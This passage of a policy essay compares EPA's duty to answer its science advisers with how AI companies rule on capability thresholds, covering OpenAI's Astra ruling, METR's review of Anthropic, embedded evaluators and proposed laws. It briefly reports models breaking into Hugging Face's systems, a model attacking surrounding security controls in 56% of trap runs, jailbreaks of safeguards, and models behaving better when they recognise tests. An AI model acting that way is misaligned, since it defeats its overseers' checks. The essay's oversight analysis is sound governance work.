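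Their first argument has some force regardless of which party controls EPA. Requiring a thorough review would make it harder for a new Administrator to weaken or tighten a standard quickly. It would also make it harder to leave CASAC out, because the committee's own review accompanies EPA's five-year review. But the requirement would slow EPA's response to new evidence of harm, and it could remove the legal basis for the 2024 standard.

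The answer to the second question could more directly weaken the duty to explain. If EPA may decline to begin an early revision because of its cost, an Administrator could leave urgent advice from CASAC unanswered until the next five-year review. The Administrator would still need a reason based on health when that review ended.

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, has joined a brief supporting the petitions. According to Shapiro and Burrus in *Amicus Brief*, the brief argues that EPA assessed the research selectively and ignored whether areas could meet the limit, given that wildfires account for 44% of fine-particle pollution nationwide. The petitions were still pending in early October 2026.

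Meanwhile, the 2024 standard stays in force. In July, a federal court in California ruled that EPA was late in identifying the areas that fail the standard and ordered it to do so by February 6, 2027. EPA is appealing that order, as *EPA Appeals Order To Determine Soot Standard Compliance* (Lotshaw, 2026) reported in September. If the appeal delays the designations, states will have longer before they must clean up those areas, without EPA having to propose a weaker limit or explain one to CASAC.

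## Who decides that an AI model has crossed a capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards or a pause. One example is the ability to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. The evidence on whether a new model has reached a threshold often leaves room for judgment, as with ozone at 0.070 ppm, and a company that decides its own model has reached one may have to delay a product.

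CASAC advises on air quality standards, but the EPA Administrator sets them and must explain any important departure from CASAC's advice. The D.C. Circuit can send the decision back. An AI developer decides whether its own model has crossed a capability threshold, after hearing from its staff and sometimes from outsiders it has chosen. Since September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to let outsiders see and publish more, but the new agreements contain little about how the company must respond.

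### What follows from crossing a threshold

In 2023 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked with a collaborator on the idea of tying safeguards to capabilities. A company would commit in advance to treating a model with a certain ability as unsafe to train until the company had certain protections in place. The collaborator later recalled in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wanting to make developers work urgently on reducing risk.

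OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by helping an expert develop a novel pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones.

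OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model needs them during development too, because it could do serious damage from inside the company. In 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, so it committed to halting further development of any such model until it had.

OpenAI's staff first choose the test scores that would suggest a model may have crossed a threshold, then run automated tests. A high score is not conclusive, so the company also considers how reliable the tests are and may ask for expert assessments or outside studies. It treats each round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. The decision is therefore a "holistic judgment", much like EPA's choice of a level.

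### The Astra ruling

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before. On September 1, OpenAI ruled in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had crossed the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

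A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that some of the answers were in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

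This is strong evidence, but it does not quite match the threshold. The first condition requires success against "many" systems, but OpenAI gave details of only one browser and one operating system. The condition also requires the model to work without human intervention, which OpenAI paraphrased as working without a person guiding each step. OpenAI did not explain how it accounted for these differences, except to say that its investigation as a whole had led it to the conclusion.

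The gaps matter little here because OpenAI chose caution when it was unsure. They would matter much more if a company used equally brief reasoning to decide that a model had *not* crossed a threshold.

OpenAI also had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough to release Astra, and concluded that they were. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5% got past Astra's own refusals, but OpenAI had further protections, including automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI also set traps to see whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. Astra never tried to, while GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, tried in 56% of runs.

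Under the framework, OpenAI's staff should set a minimum effectiveness for each safeguard. The announcement gives the results but not those minimums, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI would have held Astra back if a safeguard had scored, say, 80%. EPA similarly never said in 2008 how much ozone damage to plants was too much.

It is also debatable whether OpenAI kept its commitment to halt development. In July, other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), some work on Astra had resumed under stricter controls by August 18, but much of it remained on hold. On August 28, the company restarted its largest training run, for future versions of Astra.

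In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the document in mid-August 2026. A strict reader could argue that all work on Astra should have stopped until OpenAI had written down a Critical standard. OpenAI could answer that before September 1 it had found only that Astra *might* be Critical, and that by that date it had the necessary safeguards. Both readings seem reasonable. OpenAI itself chose between them, and it released the model on September 3.

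### OpenAI's own advisers

OpenAI's counterpart to CASAC is its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a designee, appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair. The EPA Administrator also appoints CASAC's members, but they do not work for him.

The framework is somewhat unclear about who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. In one passage, the advisory group can "determine" that a model has or has not crossed a threshold and then recommend safeguards. In another, OpenAI Leadership makes "all final decisions", informed by the group's recommendations, and can act without the group's participation. The most natural reading is that the group decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and Leadership decides how to respond, but Leadership could probably overrule the group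 on both questions.

The advisory group must give Leadership reasons for its recommendations, but the framework does not require Leadership to explain why it has rejected one. This is the reverse of EPA's arrangement, in which the Administrator must explain departures from CASAC's advice and CASAC's own reasons can be hard to make out.

OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for deploying a major model, along with test results, but it could give those reasons without mentioning that its advisers had recommended something else. The September announcement on Astra does not mention the advisers' advice. Employees, unlike the public, can ask for a summary of the test results and the advisers' recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

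The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports from Leadership, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Formally, the board has more power than the D.C. Circuit used when it reviewed EPA's standards, which it usually sent back for a better explanation. But the board is part of the company, and an outsider who thinks a decision is wrong has no right to challenge it before the board.

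OpenAI's framework makes consulting outside experts optional. The company will have third parties test a model if it decides that deeper testing is warranted and that such testing is "available and feasible". The advisory group may also ask for an independent opinion.

The group's present role is somewhat uncertain. Under the 2025 framework, the group reviews every deployment the policy covers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, though the new wording may just be imprecise.

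The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July. OpenAI maintains that the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies more on outside review. Under version 3, which took effect in February 2026, the company issues a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the dangers its models pose and the evidence for its conclusions. It has also committed to work towards having outsiders review these reports comprehensively and in public.

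METR reviewed part of the first report and published its findings on May 8. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) sets out each disagreement and includes some of Anthropic's response.

Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. A model that could do researchers' work might make progress in AI, or in a field such as biological weapons, too fast for people to manage. Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of Anthropic's tests to measure this ability, so the company based its judgment mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

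The central question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven of the 16 participants chose the lowest available answer, "unlikely", which meant a chance of less than 50%. Anthropic contacted the other five and concluded that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or lowered their estimates on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

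METR began its official review on March 6 and sent Anthropic a list of objections on March 25. Four were significant:

- The answers were too coarse. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance, the survey would have given the same result as if they had all thought there was none.
- People may be poor judges of how much AI affects their work. METR had seen this in its own experiments with software developers.
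- Anthropic had ruled out only full automation. If a model ran all the experiments while people merely chose the direction of research, progress could still accelerate dangerously.
- Anthropic assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, so that it could serve as an early warning. METR thought this was probably true but wanted an argument for it.

METR also had smaller complaints about the number of respondents and about wording that might have influenced their answers. The survey's title named the threshold, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR suspected respondents might feel pressed to give a reassuring answer when Anthropic contacted them again, though the summaries it received gave it no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard.

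Anthropic and METR disagreed most concretely about one of the five people Anthropic had contacted, who had never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this respondent "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that this made the report inaccurate, since fifteen people had put the chance below 50% and one had not answered the question.

METR expected Anthropic to correct that passage and to add the word "modest" where the report described the software improvements. It therefore published one review of the original report and another that assumed these changes. In the second, METR dropped one significant objection and one minor one but kept the four listed above. Anthropic had also sent more evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this helpful, though not sufficient by itself.

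METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

METR left a much clearer record of its objections than CASAC did on ozone in 2007. It listed each objection, graded it, and said whether it would change the conclusion. Anthropic could see exactly what it had to answer, and its expected corrections dealt with the easiest points. In its account, METR mentions no revision to the argument about full automation, which was the harder point.

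METR thought Anthropic's explanation was inadequate but accepted its conclusion based on evidence from outside the report. That makes sense for a reviewer whose main task is to judge how dangerous a model is, but a court would have treated the explanation differently. The D.C. Circuit refused to let EPA's lawyers defend the 2006 particle standard with reasons the agency had not given at the time.

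METR could not have sent the ruling back, and its review came after Anthropic had released the model. CASAC, by contrast, advises EPA before the agency proposes anything.

Anthropic could also veto publication of the review, under what METR described as a pilot arrangement. It did not use the veto or remove any text. METR had already published a disagreement with the company in March, when it questioned whether Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour were sensitive enough, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

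### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same. This was meant to address one weakness of reviews like METR's, which is that the reviewer depends on the documents the company chooses to send.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun work on these terms. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

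Anthropic has given up its veto over METR's findings. It can still require narrow redactions, and METR can challenge these in public without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, needs the company's approval to publish.

These terms seem to have required some bargaining. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic later softened its position, according to a person familiar with the talks.

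OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise because the evaluators get access suited to particular projects rather than the access an employee would have.

Apollo, for example, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI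 refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

That last term comes close to a small duty to explain, because it makes a refusal visible. But it covers only what Apollo can publish, not what OpenAI does with the findings. OpenAI also chose to start with alignment and safeguards, meaning whether its models behave as intended and whether it would catch them if they didn't. So the evaluators could do excellent work without ever advising on whether the next model has crossed a capability threshold.

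The connection is closer at Anthropic, because METR assesses the company's overall risk and will publish its results, but Anthropic still makes the decision. According to Anthropic and NDTV, METR can publish its disagreement. Readers will then have to see whether Anthropic replies. Outside reviewers cannot send a decision back at either company, though a critical report could embarrass a company into reconsidering.

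Both companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding shares in the company they assess, which removes one conflict of interest, but a company can still pick a more agreeable evaluator next time, as EPA's Administrators have done with CASAC.

### What public rules add

OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework now overlaps with law. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remains its basis for managing the most serious risks.

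SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and California's attorney general can seek penalties from those that don't. But developers write and apply their own thresholds, so the law is most useful when a company plainly breaks its own policy and less useful when the policy leaves room for judgment, as OpenAI's did on whether work on Astra had to stop.

The EU code goes further on outside advice. Companies that sign it generally agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, and they send their risk assessments to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and ask the company to reduce a serious risk, with fines for refusing. Of these arrangements, the Commission's role is closest to that of an outside body that can send a decision back. But the Commission, as a regulator,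 would judge the risk itself, whereas the D.C. Circuit asks only whether EPA has justified its decision.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. According to Anthropic, the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its November agreements as a way to keep that pledge. Under the accord, the company decides whether its model has crossed a capability threshold, and nobody can go to court if the company ignores what its evaluators find.

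## A duty to explain for AI threshold rulings

When an AI company overrules an outside evaluator, it could owe the evaluator a written answer to the advice, as EPA owes CASAC. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes something close to this. Evaluators working inside AI companies would publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Each company would then publish which recommendations it will adopt and why it declines the rest, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to its board.

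Charnock and colleagues focus on how companies control the AI they use internally, and draw lessons from on-site inspection in industries such as nuclear power, banking and meat production. A duty to explain threshold rulings also needs other parts, suggested by the air quality cases. Except for the proposals credited to others, the design below is extrapolated from those cases and is untested.

### What the evaluator writes

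CASAC's 2007 advice on ozone carried less weight in court because the committee had not made clear which parts were scientific findings. An evaluator can avoid this by dividing its letter to the company into a finding, a statement of confidence and policy advice. The finding describes what the model did in testing and whether that meets the company's written definition of the threshold. The policy advice covers safeguards and when to release the model.

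Confidence needs its own part because a test score can seem more certain than it is. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it warned that the result depended heavily on METR's methodological choices. An evaluator in that position should report the result under each reasonable choice, so that the company can't claim to have discovered a weakness the evaluator already accounted for.

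In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, warns that test results may mean little outside the settings tested. The evaluator should therefore state whether it expects the model to do better or worse in real use, and why. Otherwise the company can dismiss the finding just by saying that tests are artificial.

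A finding should also still be treated as a finding when the evaluator uses it to support policy advice. The D.C. Circuit blurred the distinction between findings and advice in 2019, when it treated CASAC's statement about harm at 0.070 ppm as part of an effort to influence policy. Numbering the findings would make that mistake harder to repeat.

### When the company must answer

The company would have to explain its decision if it ruled that a model was at a lower capability level than the evaluator had found, or if it adopted weaker safeguards or released the model earlier than the evaluator advised. "Release" should include use inside the company, because a capable model can do damage there before any customer sees it.

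EPA must also explain a standard stricter than CASAC advised. That makes sense for air pollution, because people outside EPA pay for an unnecessarily strict limit. A company that holds back its own model bears most of the cost itself, so a short notice would be enough explanation.

EPA has avoided its duty to explain by leaving rules unfinished and by replacing its advisers, and an AI company could do the same. Releasing a model without a ruling should therefore count as a ruling that the model has not crossed the threshold. If the company replaces an evaluator, it should still have to answer the previous evaluator's findings.

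A company could also redefine the threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would make large developers publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their safety frameworks. This would help, but a company could still change a threshold, release a model the next day and justify the change a month later. Companies should publish the justification before they change a threshold.

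The company also has to name in advance the evaluators whose letters it will answer. Only the statutory committee's advice triggers EPA's duty to explain, although the Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Federal Science Advisory Committees Are Being Defunded and Dismantled*, credits independent science committees with forcing officials to explain why they ignore advice. If two named evaluators disagree, the company should have to answer the more worried one's best evidence.

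### What counts as an answer

A company that disputes a finding would need to give a scientific reason, with evidence the evaluator can check. If it accepts the finding but rejects the advice, it would need to give a policy reason and describe the risk it is taking. The D.C. Circuit made much the same distinction for EPA in *Mississippi*.

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows why the evaluator must be able to check the answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had found a "universal jailbreak", a general way around the model's safeguards, in six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

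"We have fixed it" is a good scientific answer if it is true. A duty to explain would have required OpenAI to give AISI enough time and access to check.

Deciding which policy reasons to allow is harder. EPA may not cite cost, but AI companies have no comparable rule. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors would judge a company's safeguards by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under that test, a company could reasonably argue that a model skilled at finding software flaws will help defenders more than attackers.

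Lost revenue should not count as a reason. Competition is less straightforward, because releasing a model may add little danger if a similar one is already public, and the evaluator can examine that claim. A company that merely fears falling behind has a commercial reason, which the design should exclude, just as EPA must exclude costs when it sets air quality standards.

For the most dangerous capabilities, policy reasons should not justify departing from an evaluator's finding. The Clean Air Act's margin-of-safety requirement already comes close to such a rule for EPA. Under an equivalent rule for a company's highest threshold, the company could dispute the evaluator's finding but could not accept it and still adopt weaker safeguards.

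### A public record with redactions

EPA keeps CASAC's advice and its own reasons in a public docket. An AI company can't publish everything, because an account of how a model broke into a network might help someone repeat the attack. Companies also want to protect trade secrets, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that what they regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

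The reviewer should therefore see the full exchange, while the public sees a redacted version. Charnock and colleagues would let companies remove sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluator would state whether any redaction matters to its conclusions. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's agreement with METR already limits redactions to predefined categories. A bill in the New York State Legislature would have a state office specify which redactions are allowed in summaries of outside reviews, which is better than letting each company choose the categories.

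The public should always be able to see the capability level the evaluator found, the safeguards it advised, the company's decision, and whether the company accepts or disputes the finding. None of these facts would help an attacker much, and together they show when a company has departed from the evaluator's advice.

The record should also contain the evaluator's letter as first sent. After METR and Redwood Research investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, they changed their report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and told Reuters they stood by their findings. EPA has to disclose changes made to a draft rule during White House review, and similar disclosure here would let readers see what a company had persuaded its evaluator to change.

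### One test result and three answers

Suppose a company's policy sets a threshold for cyberattacks (the numbers in this example are invented). A model crosses it if it can take over a well-defended corporate network, without human help, in at least 10% of attempts. The company may then offer the model to vetted users only.

An outside evaluator builds ten simulated networks and has the model attack each one 20 times. The model succeeds in 36 of the 200 runs, or 18%. The evaluator writes that it is confident the model has crossed the threshold, because 36 successes would be very unlikely at a true rate of 10%. It also advises restricting the model to vetted users. The company disagrees and wants to release the model to everyone.

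In an answer that passes, the company accepts the count but points out that 24 of the 36 successes came from just two networks. The evaluator had accidentally left an administrator's password in a file on each, so those networks were not well defended. The company sends the evaluator the logs, removes the passwords and repeats the 40 runs, and the model succeeds in three of them. The total falls to 15 out of 200, or 7.5%. The company has also looked for mistakes that made any of the networks too difficult, and found none.

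That scientific answer doesn't settle the matter, because with only 200 runs, a result of 7.5% is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 12%, so the model may still be over the threshold. The company acknowledges this and gives a policy reason for accepting the uncertainty. It will monitor public use for attempted break-ins, run another 400 tests within a month, and restrict the model if the combined rate reaches 10%.

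The policy concerns well-defended networks, and the company has answered the finding under that definition. A reviewer could accept the answer even if the evaluator still thought a restricted release wiser. The evaluator might reply, correctly, that real companies leave passwords in files too, and that may be a good argument for changing the threshold.

An answer fails if the company writes only that simulated networks differ from real ones, that the model failed in 82% of runs, and that, after considering all the evidence, the company does not believe the model has crossed the threshold.

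The first two statements are true, but the threshold is 10%, so a failure rate of 82% is not an adequate response. The company also doesn't explain whether real networks would be harder to attack, or by how much. EPA made the same kind of mistake about leaf injury in 2015.

The company could not fix this answer by adding that the public version refuses nearly all hacking requests, because refusals affect whether the model is safe to release, not what it can do. To use that argument, the company would have to accept that the model had crossed the threshold and defend weaker safeguards than the evaluator had advised.

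Suppose the evaluator had run the same tests but written only that the results were "concerning", that considerable uncertainty remained, and that the company should "treat the model as having crossed the threshold". If the company gave the same poor answer as before, the answer would pass because the evaluator's letter was vague.

The evaluator's letter might mean that the model had crossed the threshold, or merely that it was prudent to act as if it had. The company can treat the letter as policy advice and reply that it is less worried about the uncertainty. A reviewer who followed *Mississippi v. EPA* would probably accept that reply.

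The easiest remedy is to let the company or the reviewer ask the evaluator what it meant before the answer is due. CASAC had no chance to clarify its ozone advice after the court found it unclear. The evaluator should have to answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" when asked whether the model meets the written definition. If the evaluator cannot tell, a company that rules "no" should have to explain why it is more certain than the evaluator.

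### What happens to the model in the meantime

The D.C. Circuit usually leaves a badly explained air standard in force because a weak limit protects people better than none. For AI, the same concern for protection is a reason to set aside the company's ruling, because the public would otherwise keep using a model whose safeguards the evaluator considered too weak.

The design must therefore specify whether the model is available in the interim. The most cautious option is to keep the model unreleased until the company's answer passes, as in American slaughterhouses, where work cannot proceed without a federal inspector present. At the other extreme, the model stays available unless the government shows that it is too dangerous. The FRONTIER Act is close to this. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, explains that the Secretary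 of Commerce could restrict a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

Senator Maria Cantwell favours a more cautious default. Her plan would have independent auditors verify that a company met federal safeguards before it released a model covered by the rules, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

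For a model that runs on the company's own servers, a better default is to apply the safeguards the evaluator advised until the company's answer passes. In the example, vetted users would get the model straight away and everyone else would wait. The company could still release the model, but losing some revenue would give it a reason to answer quickly. For internal use, the same default could limit what the model may do.

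This wouldn't work if the company wanted to let people download the model. It couldn't recall the copies, so such a release should wait.

Even a partial hold has drawbacks. An evaluator can be wrong, and a model that helps attackers find flaws may also help defenders repair them. The reviewer should therefore have a deadline, and the rules must specify what happens if the reviewer misses it. The company has a reason to overwhelm the reviewer with documents if the restrictions lapse automatically, but the reviewer has less reason to hurry if they continue indefinitely. A tolerable compromise for models on the company's servers would be one short extension, after which the restrictions lapse.

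### Months instead of years

After the 2009 ruling, EPA took nearly four years to replace the annual particle limit. But OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after first announcing that the model might be Critical, so even a three-month review could end after the company had moved on to another model.

Much of the work can begin before training ends. Charnock and colleagues note that companies can give evaluators unfinished versions of a model during training, so testing need not delay release. The evaluator could then send a provisional letter before the company announces a launch date and comes under pressure to keep it. After the final letter, the company might reasonably have ten working days to answer, and the reviewer another ten.

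The evaluator's own deadline should run from the day it has the information it needs. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but needed six over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. A deadline set before the first visit might have forced them to report on incomplete evidence.

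A finding should also apply to the model's more capable successors until the company explains why it doesn't. Otherwise a company could avoid answering a letter by releasing the next version.

EPA's process gives outsiders weeks to find mistakes in a proposal, but a twenty-day exchange leaves little time for that. The public could instead comment after release, and the reviewer could reopen a ruling if someone identified a serious error.

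### A company profits from its own departure

EPA earns no money from a weaker ozone limit, though an Administrator may have political reasons to prefer one. An AI company that overrules its evaluator can profit by selling sooner or with fewer restrictions. Courts defer to EPA's policy judgments because Congress entrusted them to the Administrator, a public official, but nobody has entrusted a company with deciding how much risk the public should bear from its products. A reviewer should therefore defer less to the company than the D.C. Circuit does to EPA. The company should have to show that its answer is adequate, whereas for a weak air standard the challengers carry a heavy burden.

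### Who could send a ruling back

No court can review a voluntary commitment the way the D.C. Circuit reviews an air standard, so the duty needs its own reviewer. The reviewer would only have to decide whether the company had answered the evaluator's finding with adequate evidence or reasons, and could leave others to judge how dangerous the model is.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes outside checks on whether companies follow their own safety policies. Such a check could catch a company that failed to answer at all, but it would be less useful against a bad answer unless the policy defined a good one.

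| Reviewer | Independence from the company | Speed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | High, but open to political pressure | Weeks, if it has technical staff | Whatever Congress grants, including orders to restrict a model |
| Court under a new statute | Highest | Months or years, unless the statute sets deadlines | Could return a ruling and suspend a release |
| Board committee | Low | Days | Could reverse the decision, but may choose not to |
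| Arbitrator under contract | Moderate, since the company helps choose the arbitrator and write the terms | Weeks | Only what the contract provides |

A board committee is the easiest body to set up, and OpenAI already has one that can review the company's decisions. Charnock and colleagues would start with a senior employee responsible for safety, then go to a board or similar body, and turn to government in exceptional cases. That is sensible while evaluation is voluntary, but directors who reject an explanation may delay a product their own company depends on for revenue.

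An arbitrator would be a better temporary solution. The company and the evaluator could agree in advance that the advised safeguards will apply until the arbitrator accepts the company's answer. But the company can decline to renew the contract if it dislikes the results.

Under a statute, a regulator should probably review the company's answer first, because it can hire people who understand the tests and can rule within weeks. A court could then review the regulator's decision. Whoever appoints the regulator's head could still weaken the regulator, as EPA Administrators have weakened CASAC through their choice of members. The court would offer some protection against that, but it would usually rule too late to affect the first release.

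The FRONTIER Act arranges some of these parts differently. The largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers, who would refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. If the Secretary ordered restrictions on a model, the company could challenge the order at an expedited hearing and then in federal court. So judges would examine the government's reasons for restricting a model rather than the company's reasons for releasing it.

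Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to press companies to close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. The power to send back an inadequate answer would be one way to do this, and it would be milder than an emergency order because the company could keep its decision if it found a good enough reason.

The bill may change considerably. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan is reworking it and may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so Cantwell may also be able to advance her plan as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee.

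Under any of these arrangements, a departure should go to the reviewer automatically. States and health groups bring many of the cases against EPA, but outsiders would rarely know enough about an unreleased model to challenge a company.

### Objections

**Companies will invent reasons after they decide.** An executive could decide to release a model for commercial reasons and then ask staff to find a scientific justification. The duty to explain would not expose this. EPA's duty also didn't establish whether the White House had changed Stephen Johnson's mind about ozone in 2008.

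But an invented reason still has to pass the evaluator's checks. In the example, the evaluator can check whether the stray passwords were in the files, whatever the company's motives for looking. The company can also commit in writing, before testing, to what result would count as crossing the threshold and to its grounds for excluding a run. Reasons it thinks of later would deserve more suspicion. Policy reasons are harder to check, which is another argument for not accepting them at the highest threshold.

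**The record will reveal dangerous details.** This is a serious problem for biological weapons, where even naming the step a model helped with could be useful to someone trying to make one. The public version could be very short in such cases. Readers would then have to trust that the reviewer had examined the rest, which is much weaker than checking the reasoning themselves but still better than not knowing that the evaluator disagreed.

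**Companies will capture their evaluators.** There are already grounds for concern. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined.

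Evaluators can also face subtler pressures than financial ones. METR and Redwood told Reuters that they had considered the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after serious incidents, and that this had shaped their drafting and redactions. Both are nonprofits with a record of criticising AI companies, so other evaluators may find it even harder to be blunt.

The best remedy is for someone other than the company to choose the evaluator, perhaps a regulator choosing from a list of qualified organisations. Under the New York bill, a state office could also bar a verifier's employees from working for AI developers for some time after they leave.

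The FRONTIER Act instead gives verifiers a reason to be candid. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the company had failed to act. That would reward specific written findings. It might also encourage verifiers to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, so the reviewer should require an answer only to findings that could change the ruling.

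**The duty will make overrides respectable.** Today, a company that ignores an evaluator looks reckless. Once it can publish a formal answer, it may look responsible even when the answer is poor, and other companies may start to see overrides as normal.

The strongest objection to a duty to explain without an independent reviewer is that a poor explanation may be accepted. Under Charnock and colleagues' proposal, a company would have to publish its reasons, but its own board might be the only body able to reject them. EPA's explanation of its 2006 fine-particle standards would also have looked respectable if no court had examined it.

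A company would gain much less from writing a poor explanation if a reviewer judged it and the advised safeguards stayed in place until a better one arrived. Publishing a running count of each company's departures from its evaluators' advice would also help. A company that overruled its evaluators five times in a year might have a good explanation each time, but its customers and regulators would know to check its explanations.

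**Companies may well stop inviting evaluators while evaluation is voluntary.** Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that even the possibility of a report to government could make companies less willing to take part. A duty that could delay a release would deter them more. A voluntary version might therefore have to start with written answers and an arbitrator for the highest threshold only. Applying the duty to every large developer would require a law.
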